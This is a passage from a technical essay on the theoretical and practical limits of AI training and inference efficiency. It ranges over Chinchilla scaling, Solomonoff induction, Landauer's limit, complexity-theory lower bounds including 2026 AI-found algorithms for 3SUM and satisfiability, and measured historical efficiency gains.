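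The brain may also learn more from each data point than a transformer does, which would shrink the saving. If its data constant, B in the formula, were a tenth of the transformer's, the balanced model would need about 190 billion parameters and 6 billion data points, and the saving would drop from 50,000 times to about 90. A much better learning algorithm in the brain would therefore mean a smaller gain from giving it more data, but Forethought's total allows for large gains from both.

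Only the Chinchilla formula supports the upper part of Forethought's range for this factor. The remaining argument, the biological one about short lifespans, is a good reason to expect some gain from more data, but it isn't enough to determine whether the gain is 10-fold or 10,000-fold.

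## The least data a learner can need

The Chinchilla formula covers only transformers, but information theory has limits that apply to every learner, whatever its design, and they are very generous.

### The unpredictable part of text

The floor E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of the entropy of text, the average uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. Its corrected value is 1.8172 nats per token (nats are based on natural logarithms), or 2.62 bits. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among six equally likely tokens.

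The estimate of E is rough because researchers get it by extrapolating a fitted curve to infinitely large models trained on infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues first put it at 1.69, and a later correction raised it by 0.13. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.16 above the corrected value, so the correction was nearly as large as the remaining gap. A better learner might also find patterns that every transformer misses, which would mean the true entropy is lower than the estimate.

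The floor limits how well anyone can predict. The amount of data a learner needs to get close to it depends instead on how much structure there is to learn.

### Measuring structure by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here x is the string, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. A short program can print the first million digits of π, so their complexity is at most a few thousand bits, even though they look random. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results, which takes about 3.3 million bits. Complexity depends on the program's length, not its running time.

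Text is partly unpredictable, so the relevant program is one that computes the right probability for each possible next symbol. Mathematicians write the true probabilities as μ and the length of the shortest program that computes them as K(μ). This length measures structure and leaves out chance. For example, the program for a fair coin is tiny, even though the results of a million tosses are very complex, because it only has to give heads and tails equal probability.

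### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction that favours short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain its logic, which comes down to four steps:

1. Take every program that computes probabilities for the next symbol. Each one is a hypothesis about where the data come from.
2. Give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is its length, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
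3. Predict the next symbol by taking the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict.
4. When the symbol arrives, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it had given that symbol. Then return to step 3.

Suppose "a fair coin" takes 5 bits to write as a program and "alternate 0 and 1" takes 10. The coin starts with 32 times as much weight. If the data run 0, 1, 0, 1, the coin's weight halves with every symbol while the alternating rule keeps its full weight. The two weights are equal after 5 symbols, and after 15 the alternating rule has 1,024 times as much weight as the coin.

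A limit on the method's errors follows almost immediately. Let M(x) be the probability that the weighted average gives to all the data so far, and μ(x) the true probability. The average includes μ with a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), and none of the other terms can be negative, so:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + K(\mu)$$

In the second line, the left side is the method's total loss in bits, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew the truth from the start. Not knowing the truth therefore adds at most K(μ) bits, plus a small constant, to the loss of Solomonoff's method, even if the data go on forever. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the first inequality. It also gives Solomonoff's 1978 result that, for binary data, the squared differences between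 the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 times K(μ) over all time.

No general method could do much better than Solomonoff's. Take a sequence that repeats the same 1,000 random bits forever. The program that generates it consists of those bits and a short instruction to repeat them. On the first pass a general learner has to guess, which adds one bit of error per symbol, or 1,000 bits in total. After that, Solomonoff's method predicts almost perfectly. A learner with those 1,000 bits built in would make no mistakes, but it would have no advantage on any other sequence of the same kind. Solomonoff's method is the most data-efficient general learner in the sense that its total error is the lowest possible when averaged over all computable sources of data, with simple ones counting for more.

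Earlier experience can also reduce the data a learner needs. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that, after a learner has seen some data, its remaining error depends roughly on the length of the shortest program for μ that can use those data as input. This is the formal version of the point about teenagers learning to drive.

### Why nobody can run it

Finding the shortest program that fits the data requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. A computer can approach Solomonoff's predictions by running more programs for longer, but nobody can know how close it has come.

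Even the approximations are too slow to be practical. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability (2011)* cites one by Leonid Levin, which runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. Finding a 100-bit program this way can take about 10^30 times as long as running it. For a program of 10^9 bits, the factor has about 300 million digits.

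K(μ) also depends on the reference machine. For example, the digits of π have a shorter description in a programming language with a built-in command for π. However, any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines alters K(μ) by at most the interpreter's length. A million-bit interpreter would add only 0.1% to the length of a 10^9-bit program, but it would make a 1,000-bit program about 1,000 times longer.

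Someone could also design a machine with an encyclopaedia built in, which would need only a very short program to output the encyclopaedia's text. Rathmanner and Hutter rule out such machines by assuming that any two natural machines have short interpreters for each other. They admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

For an actual learner, choosing the machine amounts to choosing what the learner knows or expects at the start. Hutter proves that, for any set of hypotheses and any starting weights, the total excess loss is at most log(1/w), where w is the weight the learner first gave to the true hypothesis. Doubling that weight therefore lowers the limit by one bit. No single minimum amount of data applies to all learners, because a learner that starts with the answer needs none.

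### Chinchilla against an ideal learner

The limit allows a rough comparison with a real model. At every token of its training, Chinchilla's loss was somewhat above the floor. Adding up the differences gives the area between its loss curve and the floor, which we can treat as the bits it spent on learning. With the corrected constants, 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens (D), this comes to:

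$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\int_0^{D}\frac{B}{u^{\beta}}\,du + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,D\right] \approx \frac{1.66\times10^{11} + 1.14\times10^{11}}{0.693} \approx 4\times10^{11}\ \text{bits}$$

The data penalty, in the integral, shrinks as training goes on, while the size penalty stays the same throughout.

Now suppose that the shortest program behind the text were 10^9 bits long, or 125 megabytes. The total loss above the floor for Solomonoff's method would then be at most 10^9 bits, 400 times less than Chinchilla's. The method would also need much less text. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla had a predicted loss 0.226 bits per token above the floor. Solomonoff's method would average no more than that over its first 4.4 billion tokens, because 10^9 bits spread over 4.4 billion tokens is 0.226 bits per token.

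The result depends entirely on the supposed program length:

| Supposed program length | Tokens the ideal learner needs, at most | Compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 bits | 44 million | 30,000 times fewer |
| 10^9 bits | 4.4 billion | 300 times fewer |
| 10^11 bits | 440 billion | 3 times fewer |
| 10^12 bits | 4.4 trillion | 3 times more |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The web is full of names, dates and prices that can't be derived from anything else, and the program would have to contain them all. A billion such facts at 30 bits each would take 3 × 10^10 bits. But an AI researcher needs hardly any of them, so the program for the useful part could be far shorter.

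Mathematical proof can't settle the matter either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string requires a program longer than that. Someone could prove that a short program is enough by writing it, but nobody could prove that the program behind human text has to be even a megabyte long.

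The estimate of how many bits Chinchilla used is firmer. It applies the formula for finished training runs to the loss during a single run, which is only roughly right. Using the original constants gives 6 × 10^11 bits instead of 4 × 10^11, but that difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the program.

### AIXI as the top of the scale

Solomonoff's method only makes predictions. Hutter extended it into AIXI, an imaginary agent that also acts. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward.

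*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, uses AIXI as the upper end of intelligence. It measures intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, the average reward an agent earns over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Human-level AI would be some way up this scale, and superintelligence, which the report defines as AI that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, would be well above that. AIXI has the highest possible score, and the report treats AIXI's data efficiency as the most that any intelligent system could have.

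AIXI scores highest partly because its inventors defined the score to weight tasks by the same rule that AIXI uses to weight possible worlds. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment, and that a large transformer might beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to win only if the set of tasks is broad enough and it has seen the same training data.

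Nobody can compute AIXI, and the computation needed for brute-force approximations grows very rapidly with each equal step up in intelligence. AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and isn't computable itself. A 2025 extension of the theory by other researchers addresses this. The report also acknowledges that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to judge AI that has to be useful in ours, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

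Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model to predict internet text resembles Solomonoff's method with limited resources. They see this as some reason to think that today's approach could achieve a lot, though they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. But AIXI assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't help estimate the ceiling for a fixed stock of chips.

### No free lunch

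The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out a best general learner. All learners do equally well on questions they haven't seen when their performance is averaged over every possible relation between questions and answers.

Suppose a test has eight yes-or-no questions, so there are 256 possible answer keys. After a learner has seen six of the answers, four keys are still possible, one for each combination of the last two answers. If all the keys are equally likely, any learner, however capable, will get one of those two answers right on average.

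The theorems are correct, but they assume that all keys are equally likely, and almost all possible keys have no pattern. There are not enough short programs to describe most strings, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than itself. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in 10^301 can be shortened by more than 1,000 bits. Yet ordinary compression software routinely cuts a text file of that size by more than half.

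The data that people and machines learn from are therefore extremely unusual, and a learner that favors short programs takes advantage of this. Even when the data are pure noise, Solomonoff's method loses only a few bits, because it soon settles on "a fair coin", which is also a short program. The theorems apply to human brains too, and they don't stop people from learning. They show that a learner must assume something about the world to learn, but they don't limit how well it can learn in a world with structure.

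### What limited computation can extract

Solomonoff's limit covers a learner with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues ask how much a learner with limited time can find in the same data. Among all programs that finish within a time limit T, they look for the one with the smallest total of two quantities, its own length and the loss it leaves on the data X:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

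The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that such a learner can extract. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to the learner. Both depend on the time limit.

Encryption gives the most extreme case. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long stream of bits that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. Suppose one turns a 256-bit key into a gigabyte. The key and the generator together make a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, so Solomonoff's method would predict the whole gigabyte with a total loss of at most that many bits. A learner with a realistic amount of computing time couldn't tell the same gigabyte from eight billion random bits, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

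Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, this time on a single row of 64 cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps from its random starting state, and they trained on 100 million tokens for each rule. They soon mastered rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, and made no progress on rule 30.

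Rule 30 is easier to crack than encryption, because a programmer who knew that the data came from one of 256 rules could try them all on a laptop and find the right one from a few examples. The models failed because they tried to predict the final state directly. In another experiment, with rule 54, the researchers let a model work out the intermediate steps. With little computation, it did worse than a model that predicted the answer directly. Above a certain amount, it suddenly did much better, and the estimated epiplexity fell, probably because the model had learned the short rule and no longer needed a long list of shapes and collisions.

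A learner with little computation may therefore have to learn more than the shortest program contains. Finzi and colleagues roughly measure what a model has absorbed by the area between its loss curve and its final loss. For Chinchilla, this is about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 90 times the program length supposed above. They find that this measure is usually several times higher than a more rigorous one. They also think that a much simpler program for the world's data might exist, perhaps one that simulates the laws of physics, but that no physically possible learner would have enough computation to run it.

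In their measurements, models given equal computation extracted the most structure from web text, less from chess games and the least from small images, where more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. So the 10^9 bits a second that reach a person's senses probably give a child far less to learn than that number suggests. But the models had at most 160 million parameters and may have missed structure that a brain would find.

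Computation can also replace data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without seeing a human game. By Kolmogorov's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the training method fit in a short program and everything else follows from them. But for a learner with limited time, what follows from the rules is new information, and AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games against itself to get it. Running out of human text therefore doesn't fundamentally limit AI in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and much of programming.

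The minimum amount of data a learner needs is therefore very small, and for some skills it is little more than the rules. How close a real learner can get to that minimum depends on how much computation it can use, and in a software-only loop the supply of computation is fixed.

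## The least computation that training and running a model can need

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit. This limits how many operations any ordinary chip can perform per joule.

### Energy per operation

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means absorbing at least this much heat:

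$$E = kT\ln 2 \approx 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

At room temperature, one joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. To convert this into FLOP, Forethought considers arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding the total to 10 bits per operation gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

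Today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, or 6.5 orders of magnitude less. The brain performs 5 × 10^13, using Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI estimate that current kinds of chip could improve about 200-fold, so closing most of the gap would require a different kind.

Even other kinds of chip may not get near the limit. Landauer's minimum applies to a bit that switches infinitely slowly or is as likely to be wrong as right. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, which uses the limit to argue that the brain is efficient, estimates that a usable bit needs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, roughly 6 to 56 times the minimum. Sending a bit along a wire takes far more energy, which Cannell estimates at about 10^-13 joules per millimetre of ordinary wire. Moving an 8-bit number one millimetre therefore takes over 20 million times the energy of a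 whole operation at Forethought's limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the limit. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

All these figures concern operations per joule, which the chip's designers largely determine before any software runs. They don't measure how much each operation achieves. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions, while the schoolbook formula n(n + 1)/2 takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both programs use about the same energy per operation on the same chip, and nobody could have learned from the laws of physics that the shorter one existed.

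Physics requires very little energy to produce a trained model. Writing a trillion 8-bit parameters into memory means overwriting 8 × 10^12 bits, which takes at least 2 × 10^-8 joules by Landauer's limit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on today's chips uses about 10^13 joules, 21 orders of magnitude more. Landauer's limit doesn't rule out software saving that much energy, though nobody thinks it could.

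### Two gains with a firm cap

Some software gains have a firm limit on a given chip, including the gain from keeping the chip busy. Processors spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other processors, so developers measure the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and calculated that OpenAI had achieved 21% for GPT-3. Meta reported 38 to 43% in 2024 for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The leading companies now rarely publish this figure, so these are still among the best public ones for very large runs.

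Better scheduling can raise a chip's utilization from 40% to at most 100%, a gain of 2.5 times. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that the efficiency of running models triples every year, and at that rate the gain equals ten months of progress.

Some parts of the computation already run closer to the cap. FlashAttention computes attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another, with fewer reads and writes to memory. Its second version reached about 35% of an H100's peak speed. The third, in 2024, reached 75% by overlapping data movement with arithmetic.

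Running a model can waste much more of a chip's capacity than training it. To produce one token, the chip must read every active parameter from memory, and it then does only two operations with each. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. With parameters of two bytes each, that limits it to 3.35 × 10^12 operations a second, about 0.3% of its peak at that precision. Companies therefore serve many users together, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. Keeping the chip fully busy would take about 300 conversations at once. A company that already combines users' requests well has little left to gain, while someone running a model alone at home can use only a small fraction of the chip's peak.

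The other firm cap is on how much computation lower precision can save. Developers trained GPT-3's generation of models with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in its V3 model in 2024. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens using mostly 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58% on a hard version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained with 8-bit numbers. Researchers at Microsoft have trained models whose parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits per parameter, though these models still use 8-bit numbers for the signals that pass through the network.

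A number needs at least one bit to distinguish two values, so reducing precision from 8 bits can gain at most a factor of 8, and probably less. Chips run faster at low precision only if they have circuits for it, which software can't add. Lower precision also makes each parameter less useful. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) estimated that training at about 7 or 8 bits takes the least compute to reach a given loss, because at lower precision the model needs too many extra parameters. Nvidia's 4-bit result suggests that better methods can lower that optimum.

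Perfect use of the chips and one-bit arithmetic would together make a developer who trains in 8 bits at 40% utilisation 20 times as efficient. Forethought's lowest estimate of how much more efficient software could become is a factor of a million, so a factor of at least 50,000 would have to come from getting more out of each operation.

### How many facts fit in a model

A model that answers from memory needs enough parameters to store the facts it recalls. To measure how many, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of various sizes on biographies of invented people. They chose the birth dates, home towns, universities and employers at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of knowledge the text contained and could test how much of it the models recalled. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about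 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits added no storage capacity.

These results give the smallest model that can hold a given body of facts with present training methods. The 3 × 10^10 bits for a billion names, dates and prices would take 15 billion parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, or about 8 billion at Morris and colleagues'. Better training methods might pack facts more tightly, but an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, so these facts will always need at least 3.75 billion such parameters. Software could therefore improve on the 2-bit rate by at most a factor of 4.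 Rounding the parameters more coarsely doesn't achieve that gain. Allen-Zhu and Li's finished models lost no capacity when rounded to 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits their capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The limit applies to memory more than to computation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, which had 32 experts and used under 9% of its parameters at a time. A model can also look facts up. A small model that can search an encyclopaedia needs to store only enough to search well and understand the results, and nobody has measured how few bits that takes. So these experiments set a minimum size for a model that memorises every fact, but an automated AI researcher doesn't need to do that.

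### What complexity theory can prove

Complexity theory studies how many steps the best possible program for a problem needs, even if nobody has written that program. A proven minimum could show how far algorithms can improve, but for most practical problems the proven minimum is little more than the time it takes to read the input. A learner that uses 30 trillion tokens needs at least 3 × 10^13 steps to read them, which is over 12 orders of magnitude below a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

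*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes proofs of stronger limits for general computers as "far beyond current techniques", and studies restricted kinds of computation where such proofs are possible. Most researchers instead rely on an assumption. They pick a problem for which no one has found a much faster program despite decades of trying, assume that none exists, and show that a fast program for some other problem could be converted into one for the first. If the assumption holds, the other problem has no fast program either.

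Attention has a limit of this kind. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers, and the output for token i is an average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

The inner product of token i's query with token j's key measures how relevant token j is to token i. A text of n tokens requires n² of these inner products, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many.

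The assumption here concerns the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which is to decide, given two collections of n lists of zeros and ones, whether some pair, one from each collection, never has a 1 in the same place. The obvious method tries all n² pairs. The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds that, once the lists are long enough (some large multiple of log n), no program has a running time that grows as n raised to a fixed power below 2.

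Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give a short argument linking attention to the search for the largest inner product, which other researchers had already linked to Orthogonal Vectors. They set the values equal to the keys and multiply every query by a constant, which is 160 for a million keys. The exponentials then put nearly all the weight on the keys that match best, so the inner product of the output with the original query is very close to the largest one. If the original entries are whole numbers, rounding gives it exactly. A program that computed attention in much less than n² time could therefore also solve Orthogonal Vectors faster than the hypothesis allows.

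The argument works whenever the length of the queries and keys increases with n, however slowly. If the length d is fixed, faster methods exist. Huang and Chen's takes roughly this many steps:

$$n^{\,2-\frac{2}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1}}$$

For lists of two or three numbers the exponent is 1, so the work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. For four or five numbers it is 4/3. But transformers commonly use lists of 128 numbers, for which the exponent is 1.97. With a million tokens, that would cut the work by a factor of 1.5, and the formula leaves out overheads that are surely much larger than this saving.

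If the hypothesis is true, no software can compute exact attention in substantially less than quadratic time for every possible text. But this limit covers the worst case, and real text may be easier. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that when the entries in the queries and keys are small enough, a good approximation takes almost linear time. The limit also restricts only how fast the work grows with the length of the text, so it doesn't rule out a quadratic program that is a thousand times faster at every length.

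Developers can also replace attention with something else, but some tasks are hard for any program. Under the same kind of assumption, Alman and Yu showed that no program can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents in much less than quadratic time. For texts of moderate length, attention also isn't the main use of computation. In the largest Llama 3 model, comparing a token with earlier ones takes as much computation as everything else only once about 100,000 tokens come before it.

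### The assumptions that fell in 2026

Some limits hold only if an assumption is true, and in October 2026 AI refuted several of the most trusted of these assumptions. Two of them concerned common computing problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Over decades, researchers had sped up both methods by small factors without lowering either exponent, and many had come to assume that nobody could.

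Anthropic's Claude found a faster algorithm for 3SUM and APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, and Claude checked their main results with proof-verification software. Both problems can be reduced to multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the very large resulting table are needed. Computing the needed entries one at a time is slow, and computing the whole table wastes work on the others. Claude's algorithm starts from a method for computing the whole table that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that serve only unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods and failed.

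The exponent for 3SUM fell from 2 to 1.9992, and that for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new exponent would make 3SUM 1.7% faster if the two methods were otherwise equally fast, which they aren't. Halving the work would require a list of about 2^1250 numbers. But the exponents may keep falling. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers found small improvements within days. It also presents a much simpler algorithm that refutes the corresponding assumption for five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

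Later that month, AI refuted the exponential time hypotheses, on which hundreds of published limits depend. They concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most k of the variables. Trying all settings takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) assumed that for k = 3 the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. The strong version (SETH) added that as k rises, the best possible method gets as slow as trying every setting.

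OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that need far fewer steps for every fixed k:

$$2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both hypotheses. By 28 November there was also a simpler refutation of ETH, reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

No one will ever run these algorithms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones. In the most favourable case, with as many conditions as variables, the formula needed 2^33858 conditions, and he lowered this to about 2^420. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. He also proved that no algorithm built to the same general plan can overtake the best older ones on arbitrary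 formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is even further from use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every setting on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

Most of the limits that rested on ETH need only a small repair. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows the exponent in the running time to grow more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it. They show, for instance, that a problem that must take about 2^√n steps under ETH must still take more than 2^(n^0.49) under this hypothesis.

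The limit on attention also survives, at least formally. Researchers first stated it under SETH, but Huang and Chen point out that the proofs use only the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which nobody has refuted. However, one of the main reasons to believe that hypothesis, that it follows from SETH, no longer applies. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hypothesis from a different assumption about satisfiability, but researchers haven't spent decades trying and failing to refute that assumption.

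The main evidence for these assumptions was always that attempts to refute them had failed, and this evidence turned out to be weaker than most experts believed. That weakens the case for inferring a low ceiling on algorithmic efficiency from the fact that people have stopped finding better algorithms. But it isn't evidence for a high ceiling, because none of the new algorithms yet saves a useful amount of computation.

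### When learning is hard although the data suffice

An old learning problem shows how much the method can matter. Each example is a row of 100 random bits, labeled odd or even according to the number of 1s in the same secret set of positions. There are 2^100 possible sets, and each label supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner needs about 100 examples to identify the right one, and a few more are almost always enough.

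But finding the answer in those examples can be easy or practically impossible. Suppose a learner guesses a set of positions and checks how often its predictions are right. If the set is wrong, even by a single missing position, the predictions are right exactly half the time on average, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. It may have to try a large share of the 2^100 possible sets, about 10^30. In the 1990s, Avrim Blum and others proved that every method relying only on approximate averages over the data has this difficulty. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is in practice such a method, because it adjusts the network using the average error over a batch of examples.

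Another method takes only about a million steps. Each example is an equation about which positions are secret, and a program can solve 100 such equations by the elimination taught in school algebra. Changing the algorithm therefore cuts the number of steps by about 24 orders of magnitude on the same data, so the limit proven for the first kind of learner does not apply to all software.

A little noise makes elimination fail. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, combining equations also combines their errors until no signal is left. A 2003 algorithm by Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman takes about 2 to the power n/log n steps, which is fewer than trying every possibility but still far too many for long rows. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard, and trust this enough to build encryption on it, though again nobody has proved it.

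It is unclear how much of this applies to AI research. Neural networks learn most useful things because a partly right answer does earn a better score. They can also learn parity when the secret set has only a few positions. Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary training solves it in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k for k secret positions out of n, which is close to the best this kind of learner can do. For three positions out of 100, there are only 161,700 possible sets. If some skills that matter for research resemble larger parities, today's methods would miss them, and a different algorithm might learn them with very little computation.

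### The fastest program

For one large class of problems, computer scientists have had a nearly optimal program since 1973. It is Levin's search through all possible programs, and it has a remarkable guarantee. Take any problem whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a setting that satisfies a formula. If some program p of length ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin's search finds one in about

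$$2^{\ell} \times t \text{ steps.}$$

Because the factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, no program can beat Levin's search by more than a constant factor as problems grow. So on formulas that have a solution, Levin's search, which dates from 1973, is slower than the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 by at most a constant factor. Nobody could tell in 1973, and knowing would not have helped, because the constant is about 10^301 even for a program of only 1,000 bits.

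In 2002 Hutter reduced the constant to 5 for any well-defined problem by also searching through proofs that one program is correct and faster than another. But his method must first search for a fixed time, which is again hopelessly long. A software-only loop also searches for better programs. Its prospects depend on how much of the search space researchers can skip by understanding the problem, and the theory provides no estimate of that.

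In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, which appears to imply that there is no ceiling on algorithmic efficiency. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is far faster. If the first takes T steps, the second takes about log T, a third takes about the logarithm of that, and so on without end.

The endless speedup in Blum's theorem can't happen when solutions are easy to check, because Levin's search is already within a constant factor of every other program that solves the problem. Blum constructed artificial problems for his proof. Each faster program may still take longer than the program it improves on for a finite number of inputs, which can include every input short enough to fit on any computer. The theorem also doesn't remove the ceiling for a fixed stock of chips, because they can hold only finitely many programs.

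## How far training and inference efficiency have already come

Since the proven limits leave so much room for further improvement, forecasters mostly argue from how fast software has improved so far. Estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### Training

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI later found that, by 2019, training a network to classify images equally well took 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. They counted operations, so cheaper chips don't affect the result. But the result covers a single, modest ability that nobody in 2012 had tried to reach using little computation. The first system to do something new is usually wasteful, and part of the 44-fold gain probably came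 from removing that waste.

In a broader 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues collected published results for hundreds of models and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. The fit gives the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues later traced mostly to two scale-dependent changes. That gain averages 2.5-fold a year, slightly less than the threefold people usually quote from the study.

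Training budgets grew over the same years that methods improved, so when a 2022 model does well, the fit can't easily separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the total by about a factor of ten. That would leave a 2,200-fold improvement, or twofold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, gives a newer estimate. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, using models that took both of two tests to compare models that took only one of them. It then combines the scores with data on training computation to estimate how much of the rise in ability came from larger budgets and how much from better software. Epoch AI's short account of the work, published under the same title, reports that the training computation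 needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

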